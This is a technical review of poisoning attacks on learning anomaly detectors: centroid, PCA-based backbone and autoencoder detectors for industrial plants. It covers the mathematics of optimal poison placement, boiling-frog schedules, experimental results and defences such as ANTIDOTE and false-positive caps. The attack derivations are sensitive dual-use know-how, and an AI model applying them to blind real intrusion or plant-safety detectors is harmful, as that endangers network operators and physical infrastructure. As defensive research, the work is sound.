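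To use NetMasquerade, an attacker needs to know only whether the detector blocks a given flow, not its model, features or training data. The attacker sends test traffic with the same packet sizes and timing as the attack but harmless contents, and takes any reply from a machine behind the detector to mean that the traffic got through. This works because the detector drops traffic it classifies as malicious. A detector that only alerted an administrator would not give the attacker this signal, but the attack would reach its target before anyone read the alert.

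## How much data must an attacker supply to shift a learned baseline?

An attacker who cannot disguise an attack well enough can try to change the baseline instead, provided the detector is still learning. For most detectors, nobody knows exactly how much poisoned data this takes. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) noted that few researchers had studied the poisoning of systems that learn continuously from a stream of data, and *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) found near-optimal attacks numerically. The centroid detector, which accepts everything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data, is simple enough that the amount can be calculated exactly.

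Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) write in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* that the question first came up in the design of virus and intrusion detectors. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph answered it in 2006 for a detector that keeps all its training data. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who supply only part of the training data.

In both analyses, the detector starts with $n$ harmless points and learns from a new point only if it lies within the radius. The attacker knows the algorithm and the current centroid, and can send new points but cannot change or delete stored ones. The radius stays fixed. Administrators usually set it by hand, and attackers could also poison a radius that adapted to the data.

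### Where to put the poison

Let $c_0$ be the centroid before the attack and $A$ an attack that the detector currently flags. The attacker wants to drag the centroid towards $A$ until $A$ lies within the radius $r$. If $a$ is the direction from $c_0$ to $A$, written as a vector of length one, the relative displacement after $i$ points is

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

$D$ is the distance the centroid has moved towards the attack, measured in radii. An attack that starts three radii from the centroid gets through when $D$ reaches 2, because the detector accepts anything within one radius of it.

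In the earlier example, server sessions are described by megabytes sent and files opened, with a centroid of (3, 5) and a radius of 3. An attack session at (3, 14) is 9 from the centroid, or three radii. To bring it within the radius, the attacker has to move the centroid to (3, 11).

Any point the detector accepts has the form $x = c + b$, where $c$ is the current centroid and $b$ is no longer than $r$. If the new point has weight $1/m$ in the average, the centroid moves by $b/m$, and the displacement grows by

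$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{b\cdot a}{r}$$

This is largest when $b$ points straight at the attack and is as long as the detector allows, so the best poison point is

$$x = c + r\,a$$

The most effective poisoning point lies on the edge of the ball of points the detector accepts, on the side facing the attack. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point closer in or off to one side would move the centroid less toward the attack.

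In the example, the first poison session goes at (3, 8). If the detector had three sessions and keeps them all, the new centroid is (3, 5.75), and the next poison session can go at (3, 8.75). Each step adds $1/m$ to the displacement wherever the centroid is. The attacker therefore gains nothing by taking smaller steps early, so taking the largest possible step every time is also the best plan overall.

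### The price of forgetting

If the detector keeps all its data, the first poison point has weight $1/(n+1)$, the second $1/(n+2)$, and so on. Adding up the steps gives Nelson and Joseph's result:

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

To reach a displacement of $D$, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points, a number that grows exponentially with distance.

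Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window of $n$ points. Under the simplest rule, called average-out, it makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current average:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

Every poison point now has the same weight, $1/n$, however many came before it. Kloft and Laskov showed that the displacement is then

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

so the attacker needs only $nD$ points. For a detector with 1,000 points, the two laws give:

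| Displacement needed (radii) | Poison points if the detector keeps everything | Poison points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

The difference comes from how quickly the original harmless data lose weight in the average. Under either rule, the centroid has moved by $D$ when that weight has fallen to about $e^{-D}$, which is 13.5 percent for a displacement of 2. If the detector keeps everything, the attacker can lower the weight only by adding points, and needs 6,390 of them against 1,000 harmless ones to reach 13.5 percent. With a fixed window, each update also discards a thousandth of the old average, so the weight falls much faster.

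Forgetting old data makes little difference when an attacker needs to move the centroid only a short distance. A shift of 0.18 radii takes 180 attack points with forgetting, compared with 198 without it, and none of the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested needed a larger shift.

If a detector keeps all its past data, its baseline becomes harder to shift and stops adapting to legitimate changes. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov concluded that the exponential law, though reassuring, was of little practical use.

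Poisoned points also stay in the average for as long as harmless ones do. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) similarly notes that when a neural detector stores old examples and retrains on them, one corrupted example affects every later update. Suppose an attacker moves the centroid by 0.18 radii and then stops. A detector with a fixed window of 1,000 points needs about 3,000 harmless points to undo 95 percent of the shift, while one that keeps all its data needs about 22,800.

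Kloft and Laskov suggested a large window as a compromise, because the number of poison points an attacker needs grows in proportion to the window size $n$. A smaller radius also helps. In the example, halving the radius to 1.5 puts the attack six radii away instead of three, so the centroid has to move 5 radii instead of 2. However, a larger window adapts more slowly, and a smaller radius causes more false alarms.

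The choice between these two rules also arises outside intrusion detection. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* considers both for systems that update a stored template of a user's features each time they recognise that user.

### Other ways to discard old data

A detector can also remove a stored point at random. The expected displacement is then $i/n$, the same as under average-out.

Removing the oldest point is worse for the defender than average-out. The oldest point tends to lie behind the moving centroid, so removing it shifts the centroid further in the attacker's direction. Kloft and Laskov said only that an attacker can handle this rule much like average-out. Working through the updates one by one shows that the centroid eventually moves almost two radii for each window's worth of poison points, twice as fast as under average-out. With 1,000 stored points, a displacement of two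 radii takes roughly 1,160 poison points, compared with 2,000 under average-out.

A more promising idea is to remove the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. Clustered poison points would then mostly replace each other. The attacker can respond by calculating, for each stored point, where a poison point would have to lie to replace it and move the centroid as far as possible. The attacker then sends the candidate that shifts the centroid most.

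Nobody has an exact formula for this case, so Kloft and Laskov simulated it with 100 stored points. The displacement still grew linearly, at a speed that depended on how many numbers described each point. With two numbers, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps everything. With 100, it was slightly faster than against average-out. Stored points in the ball lie much farther apart when many numbers describe each one, so a poison point can lie farther from the one it replaces and move the centroid more.

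Web traffic is closer to the second case. Kloft and Laskov recorded requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin and described each by its three-byte sequences. About 250 independent directions accounted for 99 percent of the variation. They then used 20 exploits from a security-testing collection to attack a detector that stored 250 requests and replaced the stored request most similar to each new one. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker had overwritten between 5 and 88 of the stored requests (2 to 35 percent).

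The centroid moved about half as fast as it did under average-out. Most combinations of byte frequencies do not correspond to any real request, so Kloft and Laskov had to approximate the best poison points by joining pieces of genuine requests. The resulting requests could be long enough to stand out.

### When honest users also send data

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data, which is the worst case. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and otherwise from an honest user, and that the honest points still average $c_0$. Under average-out, a poison point pushes the displacement up by $1/n$. An honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average, because it draws the centroid towards its original position. The expected change at each step is therefore

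$$E(D_{i+1}) - E(D_i) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big)$$

where $i$ now counts all new points, honest or not. The farther the centroid has moved, the harder the honest data pull it back. Solving for $E(D_i)$ gives

$$E(D_i) = \left(1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right)\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The expected displacement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long the attack lasts. This ceiling is simply the number of poison points per honest point. With one poison point for every four honest ones, the centroid moves at most a quarter of a radius on average. A displacement of 2 requires two poison points for every honest one, so the attacker must supply two-thirds of all the data. In general, the smallest share that can succeed is

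$$\nu = \frac{D}{1+D}$$

which Kloft and Laskov called the critical value.

The size of the window affects how long the attacker needs, but not the ceiling. The same ceiling applies to a detector that keeps every point. An attacker who supplies 16 percent of new points has a ceiling of 0.19. Reaching 0.18 against a window of 1,000 points takes about 3,450 new points, of which about 550 are poison. If the detector starts with 1,000 points and keeps everything, it takes about 30,600 new points.

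### Critical shares for real exploits

The Fraunhofer recordings covered ten days and 145,069 requests. Kloft and Laskov took a random sample of 2,950 and trained the detector on 1,000 of these at a time. They set the ball's radius so that the detector would flag one harmless request in a thousand, then measured how far outside the ball each of the 20 exploits lay.

All 20 exploits needed only a small displacement, from 0.058 radii for the nearest to 0.179 for the farthest, which correspond to critical shares of 5.5 and 15.2 percent. Five exploits had critical shares below 10 percent, and the other 15 had shares between 13.2 and 15.2 percent. The journal paper's text gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but its results support the range of 5 to 15 percent given by Kloft and Laskov (2010) in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*.

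Simulated attacks against the average-out rule were consistent with the prediction. For the farthest exploit, which targeted an old Microsoft web server, the predicted threshold was 15.2 percent. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14 percent of the data and succeeded at 16 percent. For the nearest exploit, the predicted threshold was 5.5 percent, and the attack failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent.

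Theory and experiment agree unusually closely here, but the simulation shared the theory's main assumptions. The honest requests came in random order from a fixed set of 500, so they could not drift, and the attacker's share stayed constant.

The ceiling also limits only the centroid's average displacement, and the actual displacement varies randomly around that average. With a share of 14 percent, the ceiling is 0.163, which is 0.016 short of the 0.179 needed for the farthest exploit. For a window of 1,000, the standard deviation under the model is at least 0.01, so a lucky run of poison points can close the gap. The simulated attacks lasted for ten windows' worth of data, and an attacker who continued longer with the same share would probably succeed. A window of 100,000 would make such a lucky run very unlikely, because it would reduce the part of the variation that comes from the random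 order of poison and honest points to about 0.001.

### A cap on false positives

The simple ceiling holds only if the detector learns from every honest point. But as poison moves the ball, some honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags these points instead of learning from them, so fewer honest points pull the centroid back and the ball moves faster. At a displacement of 2 radii, the old and new balls touch at a single point, and the detector flags practically all honest activity.

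Kloft and Laskov used this side effect as a safeguard. The defender sets a maximum false-positive rate, $\alpha$. If the rate rises above it, learning stops and the defender restores a saved, safe version of the baseline. The expected displacement then satisfies

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this equals the earlier ceiling. With an attacker's share of 14 percent and a cap of 0.5 percent, the ceiling rises only from 0.163 to 0.169. A cap of 10 percent would raise it to 0.292, more than enough for all 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5 percent after simulating attacks, because a much lower cap would have kept interrupting normal learning.

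The cap stops an attack from accelerating, but it does not lower the limit on how far the attack can move the ball. An attacker whose share is above the critical value can still succeed, because the exploits needed the ball to move by less than a fifth of its radius. After a shift that small, most honest points may still lie inside the ball.

The defender also has to measure the false-positive rate, which requires knowing which alarms are false. In the simulations, Kloft and Laskov had a separate set of requests they knew to be harmless. For a working system, they suggested storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the rate before letting the detector learn from the data. This delays adaptation by the same period, and somebody still has to judge the alarms.

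An attacker can also trigger the safeguard deliberately. A burst of odd but harmless requests would raise the number of alarms, and if the defender counted them as false positives, learning would stop. *Online AutoML* (2026) warns of a similar problem in detectors that reset themselves when they detect a sudden change, since poisoned data can cause false drift alarms and premature resets. If honest behaviour has changed since a baseline was saved, a detector restored to that baseline flags more honest activity, which can trigger the safeguard again.

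### When the ceiling gives way

The proof assumes that the average of the honest data stays at $c_0$, but honest data can drift a lot. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* cites recordings made at two times on one industrial testbed. Normal behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older data was useless.

If the honest average moves by $m$ radii towards the attack, the balance between poison and honest data moves with it, and the ceiling becomes

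$$m + \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The attacker's share now limits only the gap between the centroid and the honest average. An attacker with a 10 percent share can open a gap of 0.111 radii, which is too small for the farthest exploit. The same attacker succeeds if honest behaviour drifts 0.07 radii toward that exploit. Drift in the opposite direction helps the defender, but the attacker can keep sending poison and wait for favourable drift.

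An attacker can also slow a detector's adaptation to real changes in the honest data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) argues that the delay can be significant even when there is much less poison than honest data. For a centroid detector, poison on the side opposite the change holds the centroid back by up to $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, and the detector raises extra false alarms until the attack stops.

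Later theory still assumes a fixed average. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) considers a stronger attacker, who can inspect every data point and replace some with any value. But it assumes that the honest data all come from one unchanging distribution, and that the attacker has corrupted less than a sixteenth of the data points.

The proof also assumes that honest data is independent of the attacker. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) criticises most drift detection methods for a similar assumption, that changes in the data are unrelated to the model in use, when an attacker chooses changes to suit that model. An attacker can raise the centroid's ceiling by driving honest users away, without sending more poison. If an overloaded server turns away half of its honest visitors before the detector can learn from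 their requests, the number of poison points per honest point doubles. An attacker who supplied 14 percent of the data then supplies almost 25 percent, and the ceiling rises from 0.163 to 0.326. The cap on false positives does not prevent this, because the missing visitors cause no alarms.

The defender also has to know the attacker's share of traffic, and a daily average can hide a short burst. The Fraunhofer server received about 14,500 requests a day, or ten a minute, so a window of 1,000 requests covers less than two hours. An attacker who sent 200 poison requests in one minute would supply about 1.4 percent of the day's traffic but would move the centroid by almost 0.2 radii, enough to get any of the 20 exploits past the detector. If the detector stored a day's requests and learned from them in random order, the burst would lose most of its effect.

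The share of training data an attacker must supply also depends on how the detector divides that data. PAYL, for example, keeps separate profiles for packets of different lengths, and an attacker may need very few packets to supply most of the data in a profile for a rare length.

Kloft and Laskov thought that the critical shares would require attackers to send an extremely large number of requests to poison highly visible sites. If a site receives 100 million honest requests a day, an attacker would have to send about 19 million more to reach a 16 percent share. On the server Kloft and Laskov recorded, the same share is about 2,760 requests a day, or about two a minute.

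## What has slow poisoning done to detectors in experiments?

The exact growth laws hold only for the centroid detector. For more complicated detectors, researchers have mostly had to run the attack and measure the damage. They started with a detector that monitors a whole network at once.

### A detector that learns directions

A backbone network carries internet traffic between cities. Its operator measures the traffic on each link every few minutes and wants to detect denial-of-service attacks that put a victim out of service by flooding it with traffic. Such a flood usually crosses several links and may be small compared with the ordinary traffic on each.

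Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector for this problem in 2004. Traffic on different links rises and falls together over the day and the week, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns by treating each set of measurements as a point, with one number per link. The first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

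The detector keeps the first few directions as its baseline and flags traffic that lies too far outside them. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the retained directions, and $\mu$ the average of the training data. The part of a new measurement $y$ that the baseline cannot account for, called the residual, is

$$e = (I - VV^\top)(y - \mu)$$

and the detector raises an alarm if

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 > Q$$

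where $Q$ is a threshold calculated from the residuals in the training data.

Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 9 on the first and 1 on the second. If the detector retains only one direction, it will be the first link's, because that link varies more. The detector then treats any change on the first link as normal and any change on the second as residual.

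During training, an attacker sends extra traffic over the second link. In each interval the attacker adds either nothing or 6 units, with equal probability. This extra traffic has a variance of 9, which raises the second link's variance to 10, and the detector now retains the second link's direction instead:

| Training data | Variance, link 1 | Variance, link 2 | Direction retained | Squared residual from a flood of 8 units on link 2 |
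|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 1 | Link 1 | 64 |
| Poisoned | 9 | 10 | Link 2 | 0 |

After the poisoning, even a large flood on the second link leaves no residual. Ordinary variation on the first link now counts as residual instead, which raises the average squared residual of harmless traffic from 1 to 9. The detector then either needs a higher alarm threshold or raises more false alarms.

Real networks have more links, and the detector keeps more directions, so poisoning usually rotates the baseline partway towards the attack instead of replacing one direction with another.

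### Poisoning a backbone in one week

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on recordings from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 access points. The recordings had 2,016 five-minute measurements a week for each of 54 links, counting each direction separately and including the links into and out of the network. Four principal components captured most of the variation in these measurements.

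The attacker controls one access point and can add traffic there, called chaff, but cannot delay or remove other users' traffic. The detector trains on a week of poisoned traffic, and the attacker launches a flood along the poisoned route the following week. When trained on clean data, the detector missed about 4 percent of floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the poisoned route by an average of 4 percent doubled the miss rate, and a 10 percent increase raised it to 24 percent.

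*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compared attackers who knew different amounts about the network. The least informed added chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker could see the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered and added chaff only when that traffic was above average, which increases the variance more than random timing does. The best-informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but it gives a rough upper limit on the effect of this kind of poisoning.

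The attacker who could see one link raised the miss rate from 3.67 to 28 percent by adding 10 percent to the traffic. The figure reported a year earlier was 24 percent, and Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, described the increase as sevenfold. The all-knowing attacker reached 38 percent with the same amount of chaff and over 90 percent with about 30 percent extra traffic. Even when that attacker could poison any link, the best plan was to add chaff only along the route of the planned flood.

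Poisoning also affected the detector's false alarms. When the attacker who could see one link added 20 percent extra traffic, the detector was hardly better than random guessing at telling floods from harmless traffic, whatever the threshold. Keeping more directions did not protect it.

These miss rates are averages over 144 routes and all 2,016 intervals in the test week. A flood with a 28 percent chance of passing one five-minute check would almost certainly be caught within an hour if the checks were independent, since it would have to pass 12 of them. They are probably not independent, because some routes are much easier to hide in than others. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) found that the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small residuals, which made floods there easier to hide.

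### Poisoning it over several weeks

A large amount of chaff may itself raise an alarm. In the example with two links, 6 units of chaff on the second link is six times that link's normal standard deviation. The attacker can avoid this by starting with less, because the detector recalculates its threshold each time it retrains.

Suppose the detector flags changes of more than three standard deviations on the second link. In the first week, the attacker adds either nothing or 2 units, and most of these doses pass. They double the variance, so the limit rises from 3 units to about 4.2. In the second week, the attacker can add 3.5 units, which raises the limit to about 6. In the third week, the attacker can add 6 units, which is enough to change the retained direction. The detector discards whatever it flags, but by the third week it accepts doses it would have flagged at the start.

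Rubinstein and colleagues tested this boiling-frog attack at four growth rates, from 1 to 15 percent a week. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing the intervals it had flagged. When traffic on the poisoned route grew by 5 percent a week, the miss rate reached about 50 percent after three weeks. With 15 percent growth, it exceeded 70 percent in the same time.

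At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5 percent of the chaff each week. At the 15 percent rate, it rejected considerably more at first, but after about a month its rejection rate had fallen to the same level as at the slower rates. By then, the poisoning had made the detector worse at recognising further poison.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes the slow attack as needing significantly less chaff (extra traffic). The slow attack does add less from one week to the next, which makes it harder to notice, but its total is not necessarily smaller. An attacker who poisons for only one week needs about 18 percent extra traffic to reach a miss rate of 50 percent. Growth of 5 percent a week, if it compounds, leaves traffic about 16 percent above its original level in the third week, and the extra traffic over the three weeks totals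 about 31 percent of a normal week's traffic.

The comparison is also rough because the one-week tests used real traffic and the longer ones used simulated traffic. Abilene's traffic changed so much over the six months of recordings that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore generated artificial weeks with the same daily and weekly cycles but no lasting drift. They argued that this should be an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. However, the test does not show how long gradual poisoning would stay effective on a network whose traffic is changing for other reasons.

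### ANTIDOTE

The attack works because PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, and a few extreme measurements can account for most of the variance. ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed in 2009, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which depends less on extremes. The MAD is the median of the measurements' distances from their median.

For example, the measurements 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 32, but the MAD is still 1.

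ANTIDOTE uses the existing PCA-GRID algorithm to search for directions in which the traffic has a large MAD. The algorithm repeatedly compares candidate directions on a grid of angles, narrowing the range each time. ANTIDOTE also measures distances from a kind of median instead of the average, because extreme points could shift the average.

The threshold needed a similar change. The original detector's threshold formula assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the real residuals included more large values than a normal distribution would produce. With PCA-GRID, the formula greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals, so it would have flagged too much harmless traffic. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median and MAD of the residuals to fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values.

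On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector. With 10 percent chaff from the attacker who could see one link, its ability to separate floods from harmless traffic declined only slightly, while the original's declined sharply. The improvement held for nearly all of the 144 routes, and ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned training data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning.

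Some of this benefit exists even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found the original detector difficult to tune on two real backbones in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*. An accidental routing failure could also distort its baseline in much the same way as poison.

An attacker who controls fewer than half of the measurements can still shift the MAD, but cannot make it arbitrarily large. In the seven-number example, moving one of the three 10s to 12 leaves the median and the MAD unchanged, but moving two raises the median to 11. The chaff in these experiments was designed to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use, so the experiments did not test an attack tailored to ANTIDOTE.

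### Small lies about network distance

In 2009, an attack named Frog-Boiling showed the same weakness in network coordinate systems. These systems give every computer in a network a virtual position, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Computers can then find nearby partners without testing every connection. The file-sharing program Vuze used such a system.

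Each computer adjusts its position according to what others report, so false reports from malicious computers can make that position wrong. Two defences from 2007 discarded reports that looked like outliers. Frog-Boiling defeated defences of this kind with false reports whose errors were small enough to pass the check and consistent enough to accumulate.

Suppose a computer accepts any report within 5 milliseconds of the value it expects, then moves that value a tenth of the way towards the report. A single false report can move the value by at most half a millisecond. But the computer compares each new report with the updated value, so a hundred false reports in the same direction can move it by up to 50 milliseconds if no honest reports pull it back.

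The attack was more disruptive than the cruder attacks the defences were built to stop. Its designers concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure a network coordinate system.

### Industrial plants, first attempt

Later experiments moved from networks to industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. For example, a sensor reports the water level in a tank, and a controller opens or closes a valve in response. An attacker who falsifies the reading can make the tank overflow. A detector that has learned how the plant's readings normally relate to each other may flag the false reading.

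*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested detectors that use an autoencoder to reconstruct a series of sensor readings and raise an alarm if the reconstruction differs from the input by more than a threshold. These detectors retrain regularly to follow drift, using only readings that raised no alarm. The attacker controls a sensor, knows everything about the neural network, and wants to train it to accept a particular false reading. The controller and the detector receive the same false data.

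Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs to calculate the poison. One starts with a harmless series of readings and tries a series halfway between it and the planned attack. If the detector raises an alarm, the program takes a shorter step. Otherwise it adds the series to the training data, retrains the network and continues from there. The other, called back-gradient, works backward through the network's training to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter what the network learns, then changes the poison so that the network reconstructs the planned attack more accurately.

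Kravchik and Shabtai tried both programs on recordings from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore, using ten attacks that involved false sensor readings. Neither program could hide any of the ten at full size. When the attacks were made smaller, four could be hidden, including one that needed no poison because it was already below the detector's threshold. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped the three that needed poison, and halving the threshold stopped the other one.

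They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate because the laws of physics connect the readings. If a tank's reported level rises while no water is flowing in, the network has to learn to classify this as normal while still modeling the usual relationship between level and flow. Otherwise it raises alarms on genuine readings, which would expose the attack.

In an earlier experiment, Madani and Vlajic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, gradually added known attacks, labelled as normal, to the training data for network traffic detectors. This degraded an autoencoder less than a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which is some evidence that autoencoders resist poisoning better.

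### Industrial plants, second attempt

Two years later, Kravchik and Shabtai reported much more success with the same two programs. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tried to hide seven of the ten SWaT attacks, as well as attacks on two water distribution systems, BATADAL (simulated) and WADI (a physical test plant). They tested detectors that examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 successive readings at a time:

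| Recordings | Successful tests, halfway steps | Successful tests, back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 25 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| BATADAL | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| WADI | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Each successful attack took between 1 and 135 falsified series of readings to poison the detector. Most of the SWaT attacks changed the sensor's reading by as much as its whole normal range.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. The later study left out three of the original ten, including two with false flow readings that were below the normal minimum by more than 20 times the width of the normal range. The experiments on artificial signals had already shown that a false reading is much easier to hide if it stays within the sensor's normal range.

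The two studies also used different attack data. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai used the false readings recorded during the SWaT attacks, but they did not know what the sensors would have reported without the attacks. Attempts to estimate those values were too imprecise, so in 2022 they and their colleagues applied the same kinds of change to recordings of normal operation. The attacker therefore started from data that the detector already reconstructed well, which probably made poisoning easier.

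The extra signals that seemed to protect the detector in 2020 do not explain why the two studies' results differ. In the 2020 study, adding two signals stopped two of the attacks on a tank's level sensor, even when the attacks were reduced to a quarter of the normal range. The later study's model included the same four signals, but halfway steps hid both attacks at the size of the full range in every test. The training procedure had also changed, so the two studies cannot show which difference mattered most.

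The later success rates may also overstate how well the attacks work. Most of the SWaT tests used a threshold of 0.2, on a scale where the normal range is 1. Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false alarms on the SWaT recordings. Lower thresholds required more poison and made some attacks impossible. Three of the SWaT attacks were tested at a threshold of 0.1, and both programs failed to hide one of these from any detector that examined ten or more readings at a time.

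Clean data also had little chance to undo the poison. After each dose, the detector retrained on the poison and the last part of its old training data, so the attacker supplied practically all the new data. For a centroid detector, this is the worst case, because there is no limit to how far the baseline can move. In the tests on artificial signals, one dose was a tenth the size of the original training set, and many attacks needed several times as much poison as original training data. Kravchik and colleagues acknowledged that during a long attack, normal drift could make the poison ineffective, and a human operator might notice it.

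### A plant that reacts

Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, because a working plant reacts to poisoned sensor readings and recorded data does not. If a sensor reports too much flow, for example, the controller closes a valve, which changes the level in a tank and the readings of other sensors. The simulation's controllers kept running during the attack.

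The attacker wanted to shut down the plant by falsifying one sensor for two or three hours, without raising an alarm early enough for anyone to intervene. The poison itself could cause a shutdown too soon, and the controllers' reactions to it could show up in other readings and raise an alarm. To avoid this, the researchers trained one program to predict how the other readings would respond and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. The attacker used these predictions to choose safe times for the poison, then waited until a shutdown was likely before launching the attack.

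All four attacks succeeded:

| False reading | Alarms without poison | Alarms after poison | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow of one ingredient too high | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Flow out of the separator too high | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Flow out of the separator too low | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Flow out of the separator fixed at one value | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to help. In one set of trials with the third attack, the attacker fitted four doses into 63 hours of plant operation. The plant was more likely to shut down after poisoning than without it, so the poisoning had weakened the plant as well as the detector.

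This is the most realistic of the industrial tests and required the most preparation from the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues ran the simulated plant hundreds or thousands of times to design the attacks and train the two forecasting programs, which an attacker without an accurate copy of the plant could not do. They used only the program that takes halfway steps, because back-gradient had become too slow and unpredictable.

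An attacker also may not know which neural network the detector uses. In tests on artificial signals, poison calculated for one autoencoder sometimes worked on another trained by a different method, and usually worked on one that examined longer series of readings. But it failed in all 70 settings against a network with a different design. There, the poison made the attack appear less anomalous by about as much as it did with the autoencoder, but not enough to hide it.

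The same tests suggested that running two different detectors together could make poisoning harder, even when the attacker knows both. For an attack half the size of the normal range, the attacker needed 8 doses to fool a detector that examined 2 readings at a time, 5 to fool one that examined 22, and 62 to fool both at once. Kravchik and colleagues tested this combination only on artificial signals and only with halfway steps.

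## How can a detector keep learning without learning the attack?

Drift never ends in attack detection. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that attackers change their tactics because defenders track them, and that new legitimate behaviour also keeps appearing on the network. A detector that adapts to these changes needs some way to learn the legitimate ones and reject the rest.

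### When drift and poison look the same

Suppose honest traffic on a network can grow by 5 percent a week. After nine weeks, traffic 55 percent above the starting level is normal. An attacker who adds traffic at the same rate moves the baseline just as far in the same time and produces identical weekly measurements.

A detector can base its updates only on the data it receives. If an attacker can produce data with the same probability distribution as honest drift, then

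$$P(\text{learn} \mid \text{poison}) = P(\text{learn} \mid \text{drift})$$

A detector that learns 95 percent of legitimate changes of this kind will also learn 95 percent of the attacks that copy them. A better algorithm can't tell the two apart without information from another source.

The equation holds only if the attacker can imitate honest drift in everything the detector records, which is often difficult. Honest growth on a backbone network would normally affect many routes, while the attacker in the Abilene experiments added traffic to only one. The attacker has more to imitate if the detector records how measurements normally vary together, whether they come from network routes or from sensors in a water treatment plant. But honest changes can be local too, such as when a busy website moves to another city.

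Robust statistics like those in ANTIDOTE do not solve the problem, because poisoned data that changes only as fast as normal behavior does may contain no extreme measurements.

### Limits on speed and distance

The simplest precaution is to limit how fast the baseline can move. If it can move at most $s$ a week, an attacker who needs to shift it by $D$ will take at least $D/s$ weeks. This only delays the attack, which is of little use unless somebody is looking for it.

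To limit the total shift, the defender can keep a frozen reference, a saved copy of the baseline that never updates, and reject any new baseline that differs from it by more than a set cap. This stops even a patient attacker from moving the baseline past the cap, but it also blocks legitimate drift. Legitimate traffic that grows 5 percent a week exceeds a 20 percent cap in the fourth week. If the administrator then saves a new reference without checking what caused the growth, the cap limits the shift to 20 percent every four weeks but no longer limits the total.

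The cap also has to be smaller than the shift the attacker needs. The slow attack on Abilene could hide about half of all floods once traffic on the poisoned route had risen about 16 percent, so a 20 percent cap would not have prevented it. The nearest of the web exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested needed a shift of only 0.058 radii, so a cap low enough to stop it would leave very little room for legitimate drift.

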